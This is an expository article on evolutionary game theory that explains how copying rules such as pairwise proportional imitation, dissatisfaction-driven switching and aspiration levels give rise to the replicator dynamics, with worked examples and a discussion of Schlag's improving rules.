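# Imitation rules and the replicator dynamics: what happens when agents copy whoever does better

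## What is an imitation rule, and what are the replicator dynamics?

An imitation rule determines whether an agent switches to another agent's strategy after seeing how well that agent did. The replicator dynamics are an equation from evolutionary game theory, which studies large populations whose members adjust by simple rules rather than working out the best move in advance. Under this equation, a strategy becomes more common if it does better than average and less common if it does worse. A large population of agents who copy one another can follow the replicator equation very closely under the right imitation rule.

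*Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2015) begins with commuters who each choose a route to work. Suppose one of them takes the ring road and needs 40 minutes, and a colleague tells him that she drove through town in 30. He has only these two times to help him decide whether to try her route tomorrow, since he has no map of the traffic and can't predict what other drivers will do. If he copies her, his car slows the town route slightly for everyone on it, so the next driver who makes the same comparison sees a slightly smaller gap.

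We can specify how agents switch strategies and then work out how the population changes. Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium straight away instead, assuming that the drivers understand the whole game and correctly anticipate one another. Sandholm considers that assumption too demanding when there are many participants.

### Strategies, payoffs and population states

A *strategy* is something an agent does that others can copy, such as a driver's route, an action in a game, a technology or a trait. The *payoff* is a number that measures the agent's success, which for a driver is the negative of the delay. The *role model* is the agent whose strategy and payoff another agent observes, here the colleague. The *population state* lists the share of agents using each strategy, for instance 70% ring road and 30% town. A *population game* is a function that assigns a payoff to every strategy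 in every population state. An agent's payoff depends on its own strategy and the shares, not on which agents use which strategies.

A small example is enough for most of what follows. Agents meet in random pairs, and each uses one of two technical standards, A or B. A standard has value to an agent only if the other agent in the pair uses the same one.

| | Other agent uses A | Other agent uses B |
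|---|---|---|
| Payoff to an A-user | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff to a B-user | 0 | 2 |

The share of B-users is $x$. A B-user who meets one random agent gets a *realized payoff* of either 2 or 0. Its *expected payoff*, the average over all the agents it might meet, is $2x$, and an A-user's is $1-x$. Both expected payoffs are linear functions of the shares because the agents meet in random pairs. Payoffs in traffic are nonlinear, since delays on a road barely change until it is congested and then climb quickly. The definition of a population game covers both linear and nonlinear payoffs.

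### From single switches to an equation

Agents in these models reconsider their strategy only occasionally, and when they do, they react to current payoffs without trying to predict later ones. Sandholm calls these two assumptions inertia and myopia. They support each other, because judging by current payoffs is fairly sensible as long as everyone else changes slowly.

A *revision protocol* is the rule that fills in the rest. It specifies, for every pair of strategies, the rate $\rho_{ij}$ at which users of strategy $i$ switch to strategy $j$, given the payoffs and the population state. In the simplest imitation rules, where an agent looks at one random role model, this rate has a particular form:

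$$\rho_{ij} = x_j\, r_{ij}$$

Here $x_j$ is the chance that the role model uses $j$, and $r_{ij}$ is the rate at which an $i$-user who has met a $j$-user switches to $j$. The factor $x_j$ makes the rule imitative, because an imitator, unlike an agent who chooses from a list of all strategies, cannot adopt one that nobody uses. Agents also need little information to follow an imitation rule, often just two payoffs.

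To get from individual switches to the whole population, count who arrives and who leaves. Over a short time $dt$, a population of $N$ agents contains $Nx_j$ users of strategy $j$, and on average $N x_j\, \rho_{ji}\, dt$ of them switch to $i$. Adding this up over all $j$ gives the inflow to strategy $i$. The outflow is the number of $i$-users who switch to something else. Dividing by $N$ and by $dt$ gives the *mean dynamic*:

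$$\dot{x}_i = \underbrace{\sum_j x_j\, \rho_{ji}}_{\text{inflow}} \;-\; \underbrace{x_i \sum_j \rho_{ij}}_{\text{outflow}}$$

The dot stands for the rate of change over time. Suppose that 40% of agents use B, that A-users switch to B at a rate of 0.08, and that nobody switches back. The inflow to B is $0.6 \times 0.08 = 0.048$ and the outflow is zero, so B gains share at a rate of 4.8 percentage points per unit of time.

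This equation describes averages, and real agents switch at random, but a large population should still follow it closely because of the law of large numbers. Suppose each A-user has an 8% chance of switching during some interval. With 100 agents, 60 of them A-users, the expected number of switches is 4.8, with a standard deviation of about 2.1, so chance has a large effect. With 10,000 agents, 6,000 of them A-users, the expected number is 480 and the standard deviation is only about 21. Each switch also changes the shares by just $1/N$, so in a large population very many agents can revise before the shares, and therefore the switching rates, change noticeably.

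Sandholm credits Kurtz (1970) with the exact theorem, which is that for any fixed period of time and tolerance, the probability that the actual shares stay within the tolerance of the equation's solution for the whole period approaches one as the population grows. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, showed that for large enough populations, the probability of straying further than the tolerance is below a bound that falls exponentially with $N$. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Mean Dynamics*, simulated the game in the table with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, and the runs got closer to the equation's solution as the number of agents rose.

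The restriction to a fixed period matters. Benaïm and Weibull point out that if nobody in a finite population ever adopts an unused strategy, and users of any strategy always have some chance of abandoning it while other strategies are in use, then everybody ends up on one strategy with probability one, even where the mean dynamic settles at a mixture. Chance eventually eliminates the alternatives, and copying cannot restore them. In a large population this may take so long that it hardly matters in practice.

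The approximation also needs agents to revise a few at a time. If half the drivers in a city switched to the faster route on the same morning, they would jam it, then compare routes and switch back the next day. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) studies two-strategy games of this kind, in which each strategy has a higher payoff when fewer agents use it. It shows that for every such game, some revision protocols produce chaotic movement once the time step is long enough.

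### The replicator equation

For certain imitation rules the mean dynamic simplifies to

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,\bigl(\pi_i(x) - \bar{\pi}(x)\bigr)$$

where $\pi_i(x)$ is the expected payoff of strategy $i$ in state $x$ and $\bar{\pi}(x)$ is the average payoff in the population. These are the *replicator dynamics*. In words: a strategy's share grows, in percentage terms, at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. The benchmark is the average and not the best, so a mediocre strategy can spread for a while if most agents are doing something worse. As good strategies spread they raise the average, and the same mediocre strategy may then start to shrink. A share of zero stays at zero.

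In the game in the table, when 40% of agents use B, B's payoff is $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ and A's is $0.6$. The population average is $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.68$. B's growth rate is therefore $0.8 - 0.68 = 0.12$, or 12% per unit of time, and its share changes at a rate of $0.4 \times 0.12 = 0.048$. After a tenth of a unit of time, B's share has risen from 40% to about 40.5%. The imitation rule gives the same rate, as calculated earlier. If A-users copy better-off role models at a rate equal to the payoff difference, each switches at a rate of $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$. Since 60% of agents use A, the inflow to B is $0.6 \times 0.08 = 0.048$.

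With 30% B-users, the result reverses. B-users now earn 0.6, A-users earn 0.7, and the average is 0.67, so the share of B-users shrinks at a rate of 7% per unit of time. This happens even though everyone would earn twice as much if all used B as if all used A. The dividing line is one third, where users of both standards earn the same.

In that game the payoff gap changes as the shares change. The equation is easier to solve when one strategy has a constant advantage $d$ over the only other one, say a tool that saves every user the same amount of money however many others have it. With two strategies, the better one's lead over the average is $(1-x)d$, where $x$ is now its share, so

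$$\dot{x} = d\,x(1-x), \qquad x(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-x_0}{x_0}\,e^{-dt}}$$

with $x_0$ the share at the start. This is the logistic curve, the familiar S-shape of slow start, rapid middle and slow finish. Switching is fastest at a share of one half, where an agent with the worse strategy and a role model with the better one are most likely to meet.

The odds $x/(1-x)$ make the timing simple, because they grow exponentially at rate $d$. At a share of 10% the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90% they are 9 to 1. They have to grow by a factor of 81, and since $\ln 81 \approx 4.39$, the rise from 10% to 90% takes $4.39/d$ units of time. With an advantage of 0.1 that is about 44 units, and doubling the advantage halves it. Getting from one user in a thousand to 10% takes $4.71/d$, which is longer than the whole visible takeover that follows. (How long a unit of time lasts in days or years depends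 on how often agents revise and how readily they switch.)

An S-shaped adoption curve can arise without any copying, so it is not a sign that people are copying each other. The simulations by Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm with different population sizes produced such a curve, with $\dot{x} = x(1-x)/6$, from agents who copied nobody. Each revising agent tried both standards once against random opponents and chose between them with probabilities proportional to the payoffs it got. Those populations started with 30% B-users and moved towards everybody using B, whereas the replicator dynamics lead from the same start to everybody using A. The revision protocol can therefore decide the outcome even when all the protocols being compared favour higher payoffs.

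A population state is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent could do better by switching alone, which means that every strategy in use has a payoff at least as high as that of every other strategy. The game in the table has three Nash equilibria: all agents use A, all use B, or one third use B and the rest use A. A strategy is *strictly dominated* if some other strategy has a higher payoff in every population state. For example, the worse of two tools is strictly dominated when the better tool's advantage is constant.

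A dynamic is *monotone* if strategies with higher payoffs always have higher growth rates. The replicator dynamics are monotone, since each strategy's growth rate is its payoff minus a number that is the same for all strategies. But payoff-based copying does not guarantee monotone dynamics. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2024), in *Nested Replicator Dynamics, Nested Logit Choice, and Similarity-Based Learning*, model agents who mostly compare themselves with users of similar strategies, like a driver who looks at drivers on other routes and seldom at train passengers. A strategy that beats the population average can then lose users because the strategies most similar to it do even better.

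### Reproduction first, copying later

The replicator equation comes from biology. In *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, Taylor and Jonker (1978) modeled how the shares of strategies change over time in the games biologists used to study animal conflict. They assumed that each individual keeps one strategy for life and passes it on to its offspring, and that its payoff is its rate of reproduction. If the users of strategy $i$ multiply at rate $\pi_i$ and the population as a whole multiplies at the average rate $\bar{\pi}$, the share of $i$ grows at rate $\pi_i - \bar{\pi}$, which is the replicator equation. Schuster and Sigmund gave it that name in 1983.

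Taylor and Jonker mention that fitter strategies might spread because individuals "tend to switch to strategies that are doing well", but they derived the replicator equation from births alone. Economists and social scientists worked out the copying version in the 1990s, and Sandholm regards imitation as the best way to understand the equation in social settings.

The equation is the same under both interpretations, but it needs a different justification in each. In the biological model, nobody makes decisions, and payoffs are measured in offspring, so they translate into growth by definition. In the copying model, the population can stay the same size and no one needs to know the average payoff, but the equation holds only if agents respond suitably to the payoffs they see.

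## Which copying rules give the replicator dynamics exactly?

When each revising agent looks at one random role model, only net switching between strategies changes the shares. Putting $\rho_{ij} = x_j r_{ij}$ into the mean dynamic gives an inflow to strategy $i$ of $\sum_j x_j x_i r_{ji}$ and an outflow of $x_i \sum_j x_j r_{ij}$, so

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i \sum_j x_j\,(r_{ji} - r_{ij})$$

The replicator equation has the same form, because the shares add up to one and therefore $\pi_i - \bar{\pi} = \sum_j x_j(\pi_i - \pi_j)$. A copying rule thus gives the replicator dynamics exactly if, for every pair of strategies,

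$$r_{ji} - r_{ij} = \pi_i - \pi_j$$

If the left side is a fixed multiple of the right side, only the unit of time changes. The condition fixes the difference between the two rates but not the rates themselves, so agents can follow quite different rules and still produce the same equation.

### Copying in proportion to the payoff difference

Under *pairwise proportional imitation*, an agent compares its own payoff with the role model's. It copies only if the role model did better, at a rate equal to the difference: $r_{ij} = [\pi_j - \pi_i]_+$. The bracket $[z]_+$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Then

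$$\begin{aligned}
\dot{x}_i &= x_i \sum_j x_j \bigl([\pi_i - \pi_j]_+ - [\pi_j - \pi_i]_+\bigr)\\
&= x_i \sum_j x_j (\pi_i - \pi_j)\\
&= x_i(\pi_i - \bar{\pi})
\end{aligned}$$

The positive parts combine in the second line because $[z]_+ - [-z]_+ = z$ for every number $z$. If $i$'s payoff is 0.2 higher than $j$'s, the first bracket is 0.2 and the second is zero, so the difference is 0.2. If $i$'s payoff is 0.2 lower, the first bracket is zero and the second is 0.2, so the difference is −0.2.

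The rule goes back to the physicist Dirk Helbing. In *A Mathematical Model for Behavioral Changes by Pair Interactions*, Helbing (1992) modeled people who change their behavior either spontaneously or after meeting someone, whom they may imitate, avoid or meet halfway. He found that the replicator dynamics, which he calls the game dynamical equations, are a special case of imitation in this model. In *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations*, Helbing also warns that if chance takes some runs of a small population to all-A and others to all-B, the average over runs is a mixture that describes none of them and no longer agrees with the replicator equation.

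### Copying out of dissatisfaction

An agent can also ignore how the role model is doing. Suppose that an agent reconsiders at the rate $K - \pi_i$, where $K$ is a constant at least as large as the highest possible payoff, and then copies a random agent whatever that agent earns. Here $r_{ij} = K - \pi_i$, and

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot{x}_i &= x_i \sum_j x_j \bigl((K - \pi_j) - (K - \pi_i)\bigr)\\
&= x_i\bigl((K - \bar{\pi}) - (K - \pi_i)\bigr)\\
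&= x_i(\pi_i - \bar{\pi})
\end{aligned}$$

$K$ cancels because it adds the same amount to each strategy's inflow as to its outflow. It can vary with the population state, as long as it is the same for everyone at any moment.

A population can improve even when its members choose whom to copy without regard to success. Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, describes such agents as adopting the strategy of "the first man they meet in the street". If everybody reconsidered equally often, the shares would not change on average, since each strategy would gain and lose users in proportion to its share. Selection occurs entirely because users of poor strategies abandon them sooner. Weibull credits Björnerstedt (1993) with noticing that this gives the replicator equation when the rate of reconsideration falls linearly with payoff.

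### Copying the successful

Under imitation of success, an agent looks only at the role model's payoff. It copies at the rate $r_{ij} = \pi_j - K$, where $K$ is now no larger than the lowest possible payoff. The derivation is

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot{x}_i &= x_i \sum_j x_j \bigl((\pi_i - K) - (\pi_j - K)\bigr)\\
&= x_i\bigl((\pi_i - K) - (\bar{\pi} - K)\bigr)\\
&= x_i(\pi_i - \bar{\pi})
\end{aligned}$$

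*Passivity Analysis of Replicator Dynamics and its Variations* (Mabrok, 2018) starts from this protocol and analyzes the equation using control theory.

An agent following this rule often meets a poor role model and stays as it is. Weibull considers a variant in which every revising agent does copy somebody, but is more likely to pick a successful agent, perhaps because wealth is conspicuous. If an agent's chance of being picked is proportional to $a + b\pi_j$, strategy $i$ grows at the rate

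$$\frac{b\,(\pi_i - \bar{\pi})}{a + b\bar{\pi}}$$

Because the denominator is the same for all strategies, a single population passes through the same states as under the replicator dynamics, but at a changing speed. When two populations play against each other, as buyers and sellers do, each has its own denominator, so one may speed up relative to the other, which can change the states they pass through.

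### What agents need to see, and how often they switch

In the game of the two standards, when 40% of agents use B, B's payoff is 0.8 and A's is 0.6. Payoffs lie between 0 and 2, so $K$ can be 2 in the dissatisfaction rule and 0 in the success rule. The table gives the flows between the standards per unit of time, as shares of the whole population.

| Rule | Payoffs an agent needs to see | From A to B | From B to A | Net gain of B |
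|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise proportional imitation | Own and role model's | 0.048 | 0 | 0.048 |
| Dissatisfaction, $K=2$ | Own | 0.336 | 0.288 | 0.048 |
| Success, $K=0$ | Role model's | 0.192 | 0.144 | 0.048 |

Under dissatisfaction, for instance, A-users reconsider at the rate $2 - 0.6 = 1.4$ and meet a B-user 40% of the time, so switching from A to B occurs at the rate $0.6 \times 0.4 \times 1.4 = 0.336$. Compared with pairwise proportional imitation, total switching is 13 times as high under dissatisfaction and 7 times as high under imitation of success. No rule of this type can produce less switching than pairwise proportional imitation. The replicator equation fixes the difference between the two switching rates, and neither rate can be negative, so their sum is smallest when the rate towards the worse strategy is zero, as it is under pairwise proportional imitation.

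The extra switching cancels out on average but not in every run. With 1,000 agents, over a tenth of a unit of time, pairwise proportional imitation produces about 5 switches, all towards B, while dissatisfaction produces about 34 towards B and 29 back. The expected gain is about 5 users in both cases, but under dissatisfaction the standard deviation is about 8, so B loses ground roughly one time in four. A population that copies out of dissatisfaction therefore has to be larger before the replicator equation describes it well. At the equilibrium, where one third of agents use B, pairwise proportional imitators stop switching, while under dissatisfaction the number of switches in each direction per unit of time equals about 30% of the population.

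These figures assume that agents see expected payoffs. A real agent may see only one realized payoff per person, but all three derivations still hold as long as the payoffs an agent compares have the same distribution whichever of the two agents is revising. For dissatisfaction and success, the copying rate is linear in the payoff, so luck averages out. For pairwise proportional imitation, the identity $[z]_+ - [-z]_+ = z$ holds for each pair of draws and therefore for their average. But random payoffs increase the amount of switching, because an unlucky B-user will sometimes copy a lucky A-user. With 40% B-users and one random opponent each, the flows become 0.134 from A to B and 0.086 from B to A, and the difference is still 0.048.

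*Imitative behavior in a two-population model* compares a rule based on dissatisfaction and a proportional rule when members of one population play against members of another. A replicator system approximates the behavior under both rules, and the paper concludes that whom an agent imitates matters more than how. The calculations above are consistent with this conclusion for the average path.

### Aspiration levels

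People more plausibly ask whether they are doing well enough than set how often they reconsider by subtracting their payoff from a constant. An agent's *aspiration level* is the payoff below which it is dissatisfied and looks for another strategy. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) showed that this yes-or-no test can also lead to the replicator dynamics.

In their model, each agent gets a chance to revise with probability $\tau$ in a short period of length $\tau$. It then draws an aspiration level from a uniform distribution between $l$ and $L$, a range that covers all payoffs. If its payoff is high enough it carries on, and otherwise it copies a random member of the population. The chance that a user of strategy $i$ is dissatisfied is

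$$p_i = \frac{L - \pi_i}{L - l}$$

The next period's users of $i$ are those who stay plus those who arrive from anywhere in the population:

$$x_i(t+\tau) = x_i\,(1 - \tau p_i) + x_i \sum_j \tau\, p_j\, x_j$$

Subtracting $x_i$, dividing by $\tau$ and letting $\tau$ shrink to zero gives

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\Bigl(\sum_j x_j p_j - p_i\Bigr) = x_i\,\frac{\pi_i - \bar{\pi}}{L - l}$$

This is the replicator equation with a different unit of time. A wider range of aspirations slows the dynamics, because a given payoff difference then changes the chance of dissatisfaction by less.

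Gale and colleagues prefer to think of the aspiration level as fixed rather than random, with payoffs that fluctuate around their average. The two versions are equivalent if the fluctuations are equally large for all strategies. Gale and colleagues note that assuming equal fluctuations is a simplification, and it matters a good deal. Suppose that everyone wants at least 0.5. A safe strategy pays 0.6 on average and varies uniformly between 0.4 and 0.8, so it falls short a quarter of the time. A risky strategy pays 0.7 on average but varies uniformly between −0.3 and 1.7, so it falls short 40% of the time. Agents abandon the safe strategy less often, so it spreads at the expense of the better one, and the dynamic isn't even monotone. This problem doesn't arise if agents reconsider at the rate $K$ minus their realized payoff, because they then react to how bad a result was and not only to whether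 it fell short.

### Aspirations with another distribution

Now let the payoffs be steady again and let aspirations have any distribution. Write $F(\pi)$ for the probability that an aspiration level is no higher than $\pi$. Then $p_i = 1 - F(\pi_i)$, and the same steps lead to

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\Bigl(F(\pi_i) - \sum_j x_j F(\pi_j)\Bigr)$$

The sum is the same for every strategy, so the dynamic is monotone if $F$ rises throughout the range of payoffs. It is the replicator dynamics only if $F$ is a straight line over the payoffs that occur. With two strategies, curvature in a rising $F$ affects only the speed, because the better strategy still grows.

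With three strategies, the direction of growth can differ too. Suppose that equal shares of the population earn 0, 0.6 and 1, and that high aspirations are common, with $F(\pi) = \pi^2$. The average payoff is 0.53, so under the replicator dynamics the middle strategy grows at a rate of about 7%. Under the aspiration rule, 64% of the middle strategy's users are dissatisfied, compared with 55% of the whole population, so it shrinks at a rate of about 9%.

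If everybody has the same fixed aspiration level, $F$ is a step function. All strategies whose payoffs reach that level then grow at the same percentage rate, even if their payoffs differ. Once every strategy in use reaches it, nobody switches again and the mixture stays fixed. If no strategy reaches it, everybody copies at random and the shares change only by random drift.

Weibull's book reports an extreme case, due to Björnerstedt, in which practically only the users of the worst strategy reconsider. The book's illustration is a bank that occasionally closes the worst-performing firms, which are replaced by new firms that mimic existing ones. The example has four strategies. A mixture of the first three always has a higher payoff than the fourth, although none of the three does so by itself. The fourth has the lowest payoff only when the others are in roughly the proportions of that mixture,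 and when the fourth is rare the population moves away from those proportions. Users of the fourth strategy therefore seldom reconsider, and the strategy may survive indefinitely, whereas it would die out under the replicator dynamics.

Björnerstedt and Weibull (1996), in *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation*, are the usual reference for the link between copying and the replicator equation. *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations* summarizes their result too broadly. It says that play follows the solution paths of the replicator dynamics if the members of a very large population copy better performers whom they observe at random, but it omits a condition on how strongly agents respond. Weibull gives that condition in a treatment that follows his 1993 paper with Björnerstedt.

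His agents see their own payoff and the role model's with some error, and copy whenever the role model's looks higher. The chance of copying is $\phi(\pi_j - \pi_i)$, where $\phi$ is the distribution function of the difference between the two errors, and so

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i \sum_j x_j \bigl(\phi(\pi_i - \pi_j) - \phi(\pi_j - \pi_i)\bigr)$$

If that difference has a uniform distribution wide enough to cover every payoff gap, then $\phi(z) = a + bz$, the bracket becomes $2b(\pi_i - \pi_j)$, and the replicator equation follows exactly. For other error distributions, the dynamic is monotone as long as $\phi$ keeps rising over the possible gaps. It also approximates a multiple of the replicator dynamics near any rest point where all strategies are in use, because payoff differences are small there and a short piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. The Fermi rule uses a logistic curve for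 $\phi$, so it too matches only approximately. Monotonicity is enough for the connection with Nash equilibrium. In every monotone dynamic of the smooth kind that Weibull studies, a stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, and so is any state the population converges to after starting with all strategies in use.

### When aspirations adjust to experience

People get used to what they have, so a natural model lets their aspirations change over time. Whether copying still gives the replicator equation depends on whose experience those aspirations follow.

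Suppose first that aspirations follow the population average, with a uniform spread of width $w$ around it. The chance of dissatisfaction is then $\tfrac12 - (\pi_i - \bar{\pi})/w$, and strategy $i$ grows at the rate $(\pi_i - \bar{\pi})/w$. The replicator equation holds exactly, provided all payoffs stay within the spread, because a shift common to everyone cancels just as $K$ did. These agents also avoid the trap of a fixed aspiration level, because when the average rises, a payoff that used to satisfy them may no longer do so.

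If agents judge themselves by their own past instead, selection weakens. Let the aspirations of $i$-users center on a weighted average, with weight $\lambda$ on the payoff they are used to and $1 - \lambda$ on a benchmark that all agents share. Strategy $i$ then grows at the rate

$$(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\pi_i - \bar{\pi}}{w}$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, the population takes ten times as long to make the same change. With $\lambda = 1$, it doesn't improve at all, because agents who are used to a poor strategy are as content as those using a good one.

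This calculation assumes that an agent's aspirations adjust as soon as it switches. If they adjust slowly, agents judge a new strategy by the standards they formed under the old one. An agent that moves from a poor strategy to a good one will be satisfied and stay, while one that moves from a good strategy to a poor one will soon leave again. That restores some selection, but two populations with the same shares can then develop differently because their members have different histories, so no equation in the shares alone, including the replicator equation, can describe them exactly.

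### When dissatisfied agents pick at random

A dissatisfied agent might also choose without looking at anyone. Suppose that it picks strategy $i$ with a fixed probability $\theta_i$. Then

$$\dot{x}_i = \theta_i \sum_j x_j p_j - x_i p_i$$

The inflow no longer contains the factor $x_i$, so a strategy can gain users even when it has none. But good strategies no longer benefit from being copied more as they spread. At equilibrium, each strategy's share is proportional to $\theta_i / p_i$. For example, suppose two tools have constant payoffs of 0.8 and 0.6, aspirations are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and dissatisfied agents are equally likely to pick either tool. Users of the two tools are then dissatisfied 20% and 40% of the time, respectively, so the better tool ends up with two thirds of the population. If dissatisfied agents copied others instead, the better tool would take over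 completely.

Gale and colleagues mix copying with random choice. In each period a fraction $\delta$ of agents ignore their aspirations, and when such an agent revises, it picks at random whether it is doing well or badly. With $L - l = 1$ this gives

$$\dot{x}_i = (1-\delta)\,x_i(\pi_i - \bar{\pi}) + \delta\,(\theta_i - x_i)$$

They think of these agents as having misread the situation and learned something suited to another game. The added term pulls the shares towards the probabilities $\theta_i$. A small $\delta$ hardly matters when payoff differences are large, but when they are close to zero the added term can decide the outcome.

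They applied this to the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who only wants money should accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. Game theorists call this outcome the *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, meaning that no player relies on a threat that would lower their own payoff if they carried it out. In laboratory experiments, however, proposers often offer half, and responders refuse low offers.

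In the simulations the sum was 40 units. Proposers and responders formed two separate populations, and each responder's strategy was the lowest offer it would accept. When all 40 strategies started out equally common in each population and no agent chose at random, proposers settled on offering 9, a little over 20% of the sum, although the subgame-perfect offer was 1. Copying leads to this result because many responders refuse low offers at the start, so proposers who make them do badly and give them up. Once low offers are rare, a responder who would refuse one earns almost the same as a responder who would accept it. Refusers are then no more dissatisfied than anyone else, so their strategy persists.

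With random choice on both sides, low offers never vanish, so refusing them always costs something. The outcome then depended on which side chose at random more often:

| Responders' $\delta$ compared with proposers' | Final offer out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Higher | 9 |
| Equal | 7 |
| One tenth | 2 or 3 |
| One hundredth or less | 1 |

Gale and colleagues argue that responders should be noisier than proposers, because agents are less attentive when little is at stake, and a responder facing a tiny offer has little to lose. When they made $\delta$ fall as the stakes rise, the final offer was 9 in all sixteen parameter settings they tried from the same even start.

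The paper warns against attaching any significance to the figure of 20%. If the responders' random choices fall more often on low minimum demands, the final offer drops, and populations that begin close to the subgame-perfect equilibrium can stay there. The faster proposers learn relative to responders, the more starting points lead to generous offers. The result also depends on agents reacting weakly to small payoff differences, as they do under uniform aspirations. If every responder switched at once to whatever paid slightly more, refusals would disappear, and proposers would have no reason to offer more than the minimum.

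## Why would a learner copy in proportion to the payoff difference?

The argument so far shows that a copying rule leads to the replicator equation, but not why a learner would follow that rule. Copying anyone who did better seems simpler than copying in proportion to the payoff difference. In *Why Imitate, and if So, How?* (a 1996 working paper published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1998), Schlag asked which rule a learner should choose if it knows almost nothing about its situation.

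### The learner's situation

A *multi-armed bandit* is a repeated choice among options with random payoffs, where the chooser doesn't know the probabilities. Each option, called an arm, is a strategy, such as using a particular technology or eating at a particular restaurant. An arm's payoffs don't depend on how many others choose it, so a bandit is simpler than most population games.

In Schlag's model, a finite population faces the same bandit every round. Each agent uses a strategy, gets one realized payoff, and then observes the strategy and payoff of one role model. Agents know that all payoffs lie between $\alpha$ and $\omega$, but nothing else about the payoff probabilities. Sampling is symmetric, meaning that agent $i$ observes agent $j$ with the same probability that $j$ observes $i$. This holds when agents meet at random, and also when they are arranged in a circle and each observes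 a random near neighbor.

Agents also forget everything from earlier rounds, so a rule can use only the strategies and payoffs of the learner and the role model. Since the learner can't tell one bandit from another, it has to use the same rule in all of them.

Much of the literature on imitation in large populations assumes instead that agents use expected payoffs, as *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) points out. Schlag finds that assumption popular but hard to motivate.

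The learner replaces a random agent and starts with that agent's strategy. Schlag calls a rule *improving* if the learner's expected payoff never falls from one round to the next, in any bandit with payoffs between $\alpha$ and $\omega$ and in any population state. A single switch may still lower the learner's payoff, because the condition concerns only the average.

The same rules are also exactly the rules that never lower the average payoff of a population in which everybody uses them. This is because the learner is equally likely to take anyone's place, so its expected gain equals the average gain over all agents. Two trivial rules qualify, "never switch" and "always copy the role model". Under the second, each strategy gains as many users as it loses on average because sampling is symmetric.

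### What a rule must do to be improving

An improving rule has to be imitative. If a rule sometimes leads to a strategy that the learner neither used nor observed, it lowers the expected payoff in some bandit. An example is a bandit in which the learner's strategy and the role model's have identical payoff probabilities and every other strategy always yields the lowest possible payoff, $\alpha$. If the population uses only the first two strategies, switching between them leaves the expected payoff unchanged, while switching to any other lowers it. This is true even if both agents have just received $\alpha$, since they may have been unlucky with a strategy that is still better than the rest.

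For an imitative rule, only switching between pairs of strategies matters. Users of $i$ observe users of $j$ as often as users of $j$ observe users of $i$, so the average payoff rises if switching to the better of the two is more likely than switching away from it. By Schlag's first lemma, a rule is improving if and only if it is imitative and, for every pair, switching to the strategy with the higher expected payoff is at least as likely as switching away from it.

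The difficulty is that the learner sees realized payoffs and not expected ones. Let $q_{ij}(u,v)$ be the probability that an $i$-user who got $u$ switches to $j$ after observing a $j$-user who got $v$. Schlag's Theorem 1 says that a rule is improving if and only if it is imitative and, for every pair of strategies,

$$q_{ij}(u,v) - q_{ji}(v,u) = \sigma_{ij}\,(v-u), \qquad 0 \le \sigma_{ij} = \sigma_{ji} \le \frac{1}{\omega-\alpha}$$

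The left side is the difference between the two directions of switching when the same two agents, with the same two results, observe each other. It must be linear in the payoff difference. This is the previous section's condition for the replicator equation, except that it applies to single results and the factor $\sigma_{ij}$ may vary from pair to pair.

Linearity is enough because the average of $\sigma_{ij}(v-u)$ over all possible results is $\sigma_{ij}(\pi_j - \pi_i)$, which has the same sign as the difference in expected payoffs.

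To see why nothing else works, write $g(u,v)$ for the left side and take a safe strategy $i$ that always pays 0.3 and a risky strategy $j$ that pays 1 with probability $\lambda$ and 0 otherwise. If $\lambda$ is above 0.3, the risky strategy is better and net switching must not favor the safe one. If $\lambda$ is below 0.3, it must not favor the risky one. Net switching is $\lambda\,g(0.3,1) + (1-\lambda)\,g(0.3,0)$, which changes smoothly with $\lambda$, so it has to be zero at $\lambda = 0.3$:

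$$0.3\,g(0.3,\,1) + 0.7\,g(0.3,\,0) = 0$$

The response to a result that is 0.7 higher must therefore be 7/3 times as strong as the response to one that is 0.3 lower, and in the opposite direction, so both responses are proportional to the difference. The same argument works for any payoff with one possible result above it and one below, so for a given $u$ the response is a fixed multiple of $v-u$. Swapping the two strategies shows that the multiple cannot depend on $u$ either.

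The theorem also implies that the learner has to randomize. A rule that always prescribes either switching or staying can only produce differences of −1, 0 or 1, which cannot increase linearly with the payoff difference.

### The case against copying whoever did better

Under *imitate if better*, the learner always copies a role model whose realized payoff was higher. Let the safe strategy yield 0.3, as before, and let the risky one yield 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The risky strategy has the higher expected payoff, 0.4, but when users of the two strategies meet, it yields more than the safe one only 40% of the time. Safe users therefore switch with probability 0.4 and risky users with probability 0.6, so the safe strategy spreads despite its lower expected payoff.

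Under proportional imitation with $\alpha = 0$ and $\omega = 1$, a safe user who sees a payoff of 1 switches with probability 0.7, and a risky user who got 0 switches with probability 0.3. The probability of switching is $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$ towards the risky strategy and $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$ away from it. The difference, 0.10, equals the gap between the expected payoffs.

Suppose a very large population starts evenly split between the two strategies, and everyone observes a random role model each round. Under imitate if better, the risky strategy's share falls to 9% within 11 rounds, and the strategy eventually disappears. Under proportional imitation, its share rises above 90% after 22 rounds.

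Imitate if better has the opposite bias when a strategy usually does slightly better but occasionally fails badly. Suppose one strategy always yields 0.48, and another yields 0.5 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of only 0.45. A learner using the first strategy who observes the second switches with probability 0.9, while a learner using the second who observes the first switches with probability 0.1. Under proportional imitation, these probabilities are 0.018 and 0.048, because the rule weights the rare failure by its size.

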